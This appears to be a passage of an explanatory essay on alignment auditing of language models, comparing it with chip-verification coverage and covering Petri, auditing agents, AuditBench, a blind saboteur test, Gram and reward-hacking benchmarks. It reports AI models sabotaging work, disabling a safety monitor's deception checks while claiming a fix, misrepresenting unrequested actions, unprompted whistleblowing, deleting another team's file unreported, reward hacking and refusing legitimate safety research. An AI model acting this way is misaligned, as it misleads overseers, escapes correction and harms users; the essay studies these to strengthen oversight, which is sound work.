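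However, unless adoption of formal tools has grown sharply since 2022, projects without them must also have become much less successful. In 2022 about a third of projects used property checking and about a third used apps, so at least about a third used neither. If projects without formal tools still made up a third of the total in 2026 and accounted for every first-silicon success, their success rate would be 15%, about half the old level.

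Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that in 2024, projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer re-spins. The share of re-spins involving logic errors was stable or falling, while problems with manufacturing yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. After the earlier dip in 2018, Siemens likewise found that logic flaws had become less common since 2012. It attributed the dip to other problems, such as signal timing and voltage drops.

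These comparisons are only correlations. Companies that use formal verification may also have more money, more experienced engineers or better planning. Siemens' *Conclusion*, a post on the 2020 survey, found that FPGA projects without serious escapes used more verification techniques, but the survey couldn't measure how well teams used those techniques. A team can report using functional coverage with a poor list of scenarios, or formal verification with weak properties.

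First-silicon success is a poor test of formal verification because it measures whether a whole chip was ready for production, while most teams prove properties of only a few blocks. A better test would compare the number of escaped bugs in formally verified blocks with the number in similar blocks that engineers had only simulated. Intel's comparison of clusters in the Core i7 comes close to this and favours formal verification, but it covers only one processor and the clusters were not alike.

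## How do auditing agents work, and how much do they find?

Intel learned what its proofs had missed by testing the finished chips and tracing each fault to its cause. Nobody has a comparable list of a language model's flaws to check an audit against, so researchers have measured auditing agents mainly on models with flaws they implanted themselves. Success rates in these tests vary widely with how researchers implanted the flaw, which tools the agent has and how much a person reads.

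### From a seed instruction to a scored transcript

To test by hand whether a model would blackmail someone to preserve its goals, researchers have to invent a company, write its emails, build the tools the model can use, run the model, read what it did and add up the results. Petri automates these steps. According to Anthropic, a person still forms the hypothesis, designs the scenario and revises it after seeing the results, but testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on effort.

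The audit with the manic user, described earlier, needed only a conversation. Other audits give the target a job, such as overseeing a company's email. The auditing agent reads the seed instruction, makes a plan and writes a system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It then defines tools for the target, for example one that searches a mailbox. The mailbox does not exist, so when the target calls the tool, the auditing agent makes up the emails it returns.

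The auditing agent can also prefill a reply, which means writing the first words of the target's answer and letting the target continue.

The auditing agent often rolls a conversation back when the target refuses or remarks that the situation looks like a test. This creates several branches, which complicates the counting. The target may mention being tested in the first branch but not in the second. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore report three figures for such events: how often they occur in the last branch, in any branch, and on average over all branches. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.)

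*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) counts 38 default scoring dimensions for Petri's judge and notes that some never register anything and others measure properties unrelated to safety. Researchers mainly use the scores to decide which transcripts to read themselves, picking those with the most worrying scores.

### Petri's first results

In the pilot described earlier, GPT-5 came close behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Every model's average score for deceiving the user was below about 0.08 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

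The pilot's main case study examined whistleblowing. The auditing agent placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine tasks such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. Several models tried to disclose the wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic considers this inappropriate for current models, which often see only part of a situation and could leak private information.

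Anthropic's researchers then removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the model's freedom to act independently generally lowered the scores most. GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Scores also fell when the organisation's leaders were no longer complicit. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggested to Anthropic that they were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. The experiment shows what triggers the behaviour but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated developers had given the models powerful tools, broad access to information and explicit permission to act alone.

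Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran every seed with two auditing agents and had three judges score each transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. In later work on training models to behave better, Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

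### Three agents for three jobs

Neither the pilot nor its successor could show how many flaws Petri had missed. To measure misses, researchers use auditing games, in which one team implants a flaw in a model and another looks for it without being told what it is. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the flaw was a concealed objective, and three of four teams of researchers found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. But people who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, and there are too few expert auditors for a large trial.

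In July 2025 Anthropic presented three auditing agents, each with a different job, that could replace human teams and repeat a game as often as needed.

The investigator looks for a hidden goal. It can chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In one run, these tools suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed it. In the game the human teams had played, a single investigator succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick too closely to its first ideas. When Anthropic's researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and using the interpretability tools were both key to success.

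A researcher names a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the evaluation builder agent writes and runs a test of how often a model shows it. The researchers checked these tests on models with and without the implanted behaviour, and the tests distinguished between them in 88% of runs. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The breadth-first red-teamer holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel, looking for any concerning behaviour rather than a particular one. It uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, but only by producing many possibly concerning transcripts that a person then had to review. Anthropic had developed this agent for its assessment of Claude 4, where it found that conversations tended to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state.

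There are reasons to discount these numbers. The researchers had used the hidden-goal game while developing the investigator, so its scores of 13% and 42% may be higher than it would achieve on an unfamiliar problem. Implanted flaws may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training. The agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so their results are an imperfect guide to which tools would help human auditors.

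### Which tools help an agent

A single model with one hidden goal is a narrow test. *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark, has 56 target models with 14 implanted behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, while others depend on the context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

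Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour. They trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train it not to confess. All the main targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses at the implanted behaviour, and another model counted the run as a success if any guess matched. The agent could always chat with the target, and in each set of runs the researchers gave it one additional tool.

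Three of these tools prompt the target in unusual ways: prefilling, described above, text completion, and user sampling. Text completion has the target continue raw text without the usual chat format. User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each technique alone and then with a helper model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent.

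| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

On their own, the three techniques made no difference, largely because the agent underused or misused them. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often started the target's reply with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

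With the helper, the agent exposed the model that favours Anthropic's staff through user sampling, which means asking the target to write user messages. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with chat alone.

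Honesty steering changes the target's internal activity in a direction that researchers associate with honest answers. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, so the agent wasted effort on false leads.

Petri's transcripts helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the agent recognised a model that defers to its users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But its success with a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's default seeds at the time were about high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with the implanted behaviours. The result is therefore stronger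 evidence against running the default seeds on an unrelated problem than against Petri itself.

The agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One target grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

Interpretability tools helped less than Anthropic's 2025 work had suggested. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues modelled their document training on the earlier hidden-goal experiment, so the tools' earlier success may partly reflect the kind of model they were tested on.

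The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles the models developers will need to audit in future. They add that such narrow training leaves traces that may make all their targets easier to audit than a model whose flaw emerged more gradually.

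Two features of the test also inflate the agents' scores. A run can count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and in a real audit someone would have to work out which guess was right. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. However, a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might need less help from the tools.

### A blind test of a complete audit

The *AuditBench* agent worked without a person, but Anthropic's pre-release audits combine an agent with a human researcher. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested that combination in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. They ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri with the settings of a real audit, about 700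 seeds and 2,100 transcripts.

Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were which. He classified all five models correctly, and for each saboteur he estimated a probability above 97% that it was trying to sabotage the company.

The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. The judge had almost always flagged the evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A dimension called "unprompted bizarre behaviour" was especially useful.

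One of these transcripts shows why reading them matters. An employee asks the target to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing because it runs out of memory. The target rewrites the functions that load the monitor's patterns for deception and self-preservation so that they return empty lists, then reports that the monitor is fixed. The monitor no longer crashes, but it has stopped detecting either behaviour.

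The game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone. The game was easier in other respects, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and each sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only did slightly worse work to be much harder to catch. An auditor would have to compare its average performance over many tasks, and they have not seen their agents do that comparison well.

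### What audits of real models have found

Researchers auditing a real model have no known answers to check their findings against. They can count the misbehaviour they see, but they then have to decide what caused it.

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive for sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of the transcripts. Gram is a modified version of Petri for coding and research agents. In some scenarios, a misaligned model would have reason to protect itself or seek power. In others, sabotage would help the model finish a legitimate task in a way the user didn't intend.

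A companion post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, explains why the team changed Petri. Petri's auditing agent tries to bring out bad behaviour, sometimes by prefilling the target's reply with misaligned reasoning. If the target continues such a reply, this shows that an auditor can push it into misbehaving, but not that it would do so unprompted. Gram therefore has a neutral mode, in which the auditing agent only simulates the surroundings and watches. The 2–3% rate comes from this mode, and it rose to as much as 8% when the auditing agent tried to provoke the models.

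Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to "overeagerness", which took two forms. Sometimes the model recognised the scenario as fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI. At other times it pursued its task so hard that it ignored the user's unstated limits. The second tendency seemed stronger in more capable models.

The team built an experimental investigator to look for causes. It recreates a case in a fixed environment and changes one detail at a time. In one case, the target model was summarising a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. When the investigator deleted a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. In general, making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges brought the rate close to zero.

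This result could mean that the scenarios caused most of the misbehaviour and the models are mostly fine. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked how much of Gram's signal came from particular trigger phrases. A member of the team replied that a model so sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, since people will never avoid them all. Both views can be right, because the low rate in realistic scenarios is reassuring about deliberate sabotage, but a user could still write a triggering sentence by accident.

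The same team also tested Gemini on tasks in Google's real internal code, including code that monitors models for scheming. No model schemed unless the researchers added a prompt giving it a hidden goal or encouraging it to act more independently. These tests are more realistic than Gram's but cover far fewer situations.

The UK AI Security Institute used Petri to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They found Petri's own simulations often unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they examined the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to the company's servers and recreated its tools and instructions for their tests.

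The audit found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but all those that people checked were false alarms. The audit also found that the two newest Claude models often refused to help with safety research, such as work to make models less autonomous, though the team had not set out to measure this.

The auditing agent caused some of these refusals. The team had instructed it to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks look suspicious. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into one to teach the model to do pupils' homework for them. The team removed the instruction and reran those scenarios. Souly and colleagues also caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping detection, and that their tests could miss such sabotage.

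### The same target with a different auditor

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of auditing agent affects a Petri score. They studied reward hacking, which in their tests meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Scores run from 1 to 10, and almost every figure below is an average over 20 audits.

| Auditing agent | Target model | No extra material | With a real codebase | With benchmark transcripts |
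|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When the auditing agent had no extra material, Grok 4.5 appeared almost free of reward hacking with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, but scored 4.8 with another copy of Grok 4.5. The other columns show the scores when the researchers gave the agent material to work from. A real codebase, which other researchers had used to make audits more realistic, lowered the higher scores. The codebase may have made the agent less inventive, or the target may cheat less when a task looks real.

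For the last column, Slater and colleagues gave the auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour and a short summary of the benchmark that the transcripts came from. When they supplied only the summary, a paragraph about the behaviour and how to test for it, most of the increase remained. The summary, rather than the transcripts, had apparently accounted for most of the increase, which suggests that the auditing agents had lacked a clear idea of what to look for. The increase disappeared when the team switched to another group's seeds for the same behaviour, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

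An auditing agent may also be unable to run an audit. In the tests of harmful compliance, safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the auditors, blocked many of its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, so the researchers had to leave it out of the analysis.

Repeating an audit with the same auditor can also change the conditions. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that, by default, the auditing agent invents the data, the users and the target's software anew in every run. If two runs of the same seed give different results, the cause may be the target or the new environment.

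### What already runs at the push of a button

Petri's third major version, released in May 2026, makes it easier to address some of these problems without building an audit from scratch. Anthropic separated the auditing agent from the target so that users can modify each separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside a coding agent's actual software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists Claude Code and its counterparts from OpenAI and Google as the available coding agents. The target gets its real instructions and tools, and the auditing agent can only talk to it as a user would. Meridian Labs developed Dish with the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers had earlier rebuilt Claude Code's set-up by hand.

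A second add-on, Bloom, automates part of the specification. The user picks a behaviour, such as encouraging delusions, and the tool generates the scenarios and the dimensions for scoring them. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* shows the whole process in three short commands. Bloom is the closest counterpart so far to a formal app that generates its own properties, although users can edit the scenarios before running them.

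Developers and governments already use these tools in their decisions about models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it publishes such results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri in its own testing of Sonnet 4.5. Slater and colleagues list other uses, including an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and a study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the latter study, describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

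The experts at these organisations do much more than run the tool. Anthropic's blind test used about 700 seeds, nearly four times as many as Petri 2.0 offered the public. Writing seeds takes skill. When writing them, Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time collecting ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They test drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, to check that a seed can bring out the behaviour at all. Then they read the transcripts and revise. If a seed leaves out background, the auditing agent tends to invent implausible details.

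Experts also have to interpret changes in the scores. While preparing Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that makes the auditing agent redo unrealistic messages. Several models then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some of the models had probably overlooked the opportunities to misbehave, because the more realistic scenarios presented them later and surrounded them with routine material. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the change for better behaviour.

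## What would coverage mean for an alignment audit?

A clean audit means more if the developer knows how thorough the search was. Petri scores the target's behaviour but not the quality of the search. Chip engineers judge the quality of a search with coverage metrics, and several of these have at least a rough counterpart in auditing.

### Seeds, implanted flaws and missed opportunities

Measuring how much of a list of seed instructions has been run resembles functional coverage, since a full score means only that everything on a list people wrote has been tried. But a hardware scenario such as "the queue becomes full" is an exact condition, so a simulator can record whether it occurred. A seed is a short text that an auditing agent has to interpret, and the agent may run it without producing the situation its author intended. A fair count would include a seed only after a person or a judge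 had confirmed from the transcript that the situation occurred.

Developers could also build the list by combining categories from a taxonomy. Suppose a developer names 20 worrying behaviours, 10 kinds of user, 10 kinds of deployment and 5 languages. That makes 10,000 combinations, and Petri 2.0's 181 seeds would cover less than 2% of them if each seed covered one. But the percentage depends heavily on the categories, and broader ones would raise it without any extra tests.

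The share of implanted behaviours that an auditor finds resembles mutation coverage. It is the most informative of these counterparts because, unlike a seed count, it tests whether an audit would notice a flaw. A verification tool plants thousands of faults in a chip design automatically, but researchers have to train a model for each behaviour, so *AuditBench* has only 14. Engineers also plant faults in the design they are about to manufacture, whereas researchers usually implant behaviours in a different model from the one a developer wants to release. Anthropic's blind test came closer because its saboteur models were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success in *AuditBench* also depended heavily on how researchers had implanted the flaw, so a detection rate measured on one kind of flaw may not apply to another.

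A target passes an audit vacuously if it never had a chance to misbehave. Anthropic saw something similar while preparing Petri 2.0, when some models apparently overlooked the opportunities to misbehave in the new scenarios. An auditor can check for this by running the same seed on a model known to misbehave, as Anthropic's researchers sometimes do with draft seeds. If that model also passes, the target's pass is weak evidence of good behavior.

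*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a leading benchmark of command-line and coding tasks to measure reward hacking, here meaning that an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. Each adapted task contains a deliberately placed loophole, which guarantees an opportunity to cheat, and software can detect whether the agent used it. Efroni chose this design because human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. An agent that never comes across the loophole passes vacuously, so such an audit should also record whether the agent saw it. Like a list of seeds, the loopholes include only the kinds of cheating that someone thought of.

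An audit's set-up limits the situations it tests, as constraints limit the inputs a formal proof considers. If every simulated user writes fluent English, the audit is over-constrained, like a proof about a queue that assumes no write ever arrives while the queue is full. A formal tool can list the code that its constraints make unreachable, but nobody can produce such a list for a language model. Someone therefore has to compare the audit with records of how people use the model.

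The depth of a bounded proof corresponds loosely to the length of a conversation. One *AuditBench* target grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, and an auditor that stopped after two or three exchanges might not notice. Engineers could work out from the design of the Sun processor's switch that a depth of 24 ticks was enough, but there is no equivalent calculation for how many exchanges it takes a model to show everything it might do.

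### The search for a neural counterpart to code coverage

Code coverage has no good counterpart in an alignment audit. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of arithmetic routines that every input passes through. One network behaves differently from another because of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, a single randomly chosen input could execute 100% of the code. A cone of influence would be just as uninformative, since almost every part of a network can affect almost every output.

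Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit in the network that combines its inputs into one output number. The metric counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test:

`neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons`

The same random input that executed all the code typically covered less than 10% of the neurons, so the new metric at least left room for improvement. Pei and colleagues then generated images and other inputs that activated more neurons and made several similar networks disagree. The disagreements let them find errors without labelled answers, because if one driving system turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong. In one example, a driving network steered correctly on an image of a road but turned towards the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The method found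 thousands of errors in 15 networks.

These results did not show that neuron coverage had found the errors, because the search was also looking for disagreement. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raised an early doubt. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran a larger test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two standard methods for altering an image so that a network misreads it, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total.

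Test sets with higher neuron coverage did not reliably expose more errors, as they should have if coverage measured test quality. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors exposed, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results. The added term pushes all neurons in a layer towards similar levels of activity, which realistic images would not necessarily produce. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call the metric useless. Chip engineers are given a similar warning about writing properties merely to close a gap in a coverage report.

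Another weakness is that the coverage figure depends on the chosen threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six neurons, where the same test covers 67% of them at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a successor, Neural Coverage (NLC), that needs no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the tests, and how they vary together.

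Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC does not behave like a coverage metric. Suppose a neuron's output is 10 in one test and −10 in another. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the test set has grown. Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Starting with the outputs of 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, and starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments, the order of the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

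Most of this research used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied seven coverage criteria to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These models are old and small by current standards, but the results show familiar problems. On one kind of task, an ordinary set of test sentences covered 97%, 60% or 37% of Llama-2's neurons, depending on the threshold. On BERT, coverage at the lowest threshold was 100% from the start, so no further test could raise it.

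Ren and colleagues then enlarged a test set in two ways, adding either sentences altered so that the model got them wrong or sentences with random changes that left the answer intact. If coverage responded to errors, the first group should have raised it much more, but the average difference was about 0.3 percentage points. Nearly all the increase came from adding new sentences of any kind.

The criteria did better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues built sets of near-copies by slightly rewording a few sentences, and in 26 of 33 configurations the coverage scores ranked the original set and two sets of near-copies in the expected order. A similar measure might help an auditor notice that 1,000 transcripts are variations on a few conversations. This would be a modest but practical use for coverage, because a clean audit is much weaker evidence when its transcripts are repetitive.

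Neurons may also be the wrong units to count. Researchers now often describe a model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable topics or ideas. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the share of task-relevant features that a set of texts activates, and uses this measure to create varied training data.

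An auditor could borrow the idea by choosing features related to deception and checking whether the transcripts ever activate them. If they never do, the audit has probably missed something. High coverage would be harder to interpret. *Less is Enough* calls its measure exact, but it is exact only for the features someone has selected as relevant. A feature related to deception may also activate when the model is merely reading about a fraud. And even if the model does behave deceptively, the judge may not recognise it, just as a test can run a line of code without checking the output.

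### How much 1,000 clean transcripts can rule out

Without a reliable way to measure how much of a model's behaviour an audit has covered, developers can still calculate what a clean sample supports. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations. The chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

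`upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n`

For 1,000 clean transcripts, the upper bound on the rate of bad conversations is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, an audit of this size would come out clean less than one time in 20. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 bad conversations in 10 million, and a popular model can have far more than 10 million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean transcripts.

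This calculation assumes that the judge notices every bad transcript and that each transcript is drawn independently. The table shows how the bound changes when one of these assumptions fails.

| What is true of the 1,000 clean transcripts | Upper bound | Bad conversations allowed in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent and the judge misses nothing | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| The judge catches 80% of bad transcripts | 0.375% | 37,500 |
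| They come from 111 seeds, and runs of one seed are moderately alike | about 1.5% | 150,000 |
| They come from 111 seeds, and all runs of one seed behave alike | 2.7% | 270,000 |

In the second row, a judge that catches 80% of bad transcripts would flag only 0.8p of all transcripts, so p can be a quarter higher before the audit would probably reveal it. The second-to-last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same seed, which makes the 1,000 transcripts equivalent to about 200 independent ones under a standard correction from survey statistics. The last row assumes that nine runs of a seed provide no more information than one, which leaves 111 independent observations. An auditor can't tell from a completely clean audit which of these rows applies, because they can estimate how alike the runs are only if some of them differ.

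Repetition weakens the bound far more than an imperfect judge does, at least with these numbers. The two problems also interact. If a seed brings out the same misbehaviour nine times and the judge has an independent 20% chance of missing each case, it will almost certainly catch at least one. But if the judge can't detect this type of misbehaviour at all, it will miss all nine.

The 80% figure is hard to establish. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated how often its automated monitor missed cheating by running it on examples that people had already found. People may have found mainly the obvious examples, so the monitor could miss subtle ones more often than estimated. The report treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss other cases. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every successful case of cheating it reported from its own transcripts.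 That removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool never flagged, and NIST says its figures are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

Transcripts that give the target no chance to misbehave weaken the result further. If half of the 1,000 transcripts are like this, only 500 count, and the bound doubles to 0.6%. The new bound applies to conversations that offer a chance to misbehave, so a developer who wants the overall rate also has to know how common those conversations are.

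### What seven out of ten means

Small samples also limit what anyone can conclude from tests with implanted behaviours. Anthropic's breadth-first red-teamer found seven of ten, but with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%. Even then, the interval would account only for chance and wouldn't show how well the red-teamer detects flaws unlike the ones the researchers implanted.

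The difference matters to someone deciding whether to release a model. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a serious hidden flaw and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects 70% of such flaws, a clean audit lowers the probability that the model is flawed from 20% to 7%. If it detects 35%, the probability falls only to 14%, and if it detects 93%, it falls to less than 2%. A test with ten implanted behaviours isn't enough to distinguish well between an auditor whose clean result leaves a 14% probability of a flaw and one whose clean result leaves less than 2%.

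These calculations apply only to conversations like those in the audit. The true rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use could be lower, because auditing agents often try to provoke it, or higher, because users will create situations that no seed describes. More transcripts from the same seeds would tighten the statistical bound without correcting either problem. Drawing scenarios at random from records of real conversations would help with existing uses of a model, though not with new ones.

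### Reading a score from the Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

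Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

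The scores can be used to compare models on these scenarios, since every model faced the same ones. A gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, just above that interval, but its own score is presumably uncertain too. A buyer could therefore be fairly confident that both cheat less on this benchmark than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but less sure which of the two cheats less.

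An average over 25 scenarios can also hide different patterns. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first model might be safe for most work and dangerous for one type of task. Even with a score of zero, if all runs of a scenario behaved alike, 25 scenarios would give an upper bound of about 11% on the share of similar scenarios in which the model would cheat, by the same formula as before.

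The score also doesn't estimate how often a model cheats in general. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. The later Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios. Part of that difference may come from the model, but tasks and wording can also change a rate greatly.

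*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) demonstrates this with a chess test. The instructions told OpenAI's Astra that the test would measure its ability to beat the best chess programs, and a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" to the instructions as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs without engine use are consistent with a true rate of up to 45%, but the difference from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

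Hoang argues that the original instructions were ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count those tools as part of its ability. On that reading, the 20 runs show a misunderstanding rather than cheating. But Astra never mentioned the engine in its final answers, and a user would want to know about it under either reading. Benchmark designers have to settle such questions before they can count anything, and a different but reasonable decision could change the score from 100% to zero.

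A low reward-hacking score is also weak evidence about other risks. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on reward hacking. Gray Swan sorts its 17 benchmarks into nine risk areas, with reward hacking under "loss of control". If someone used these areas as a coverage checklist, running the reward-hacking benchmark would be enough to mark "loss of control" as covered, even if no test had examined whether a model resists being shut down.

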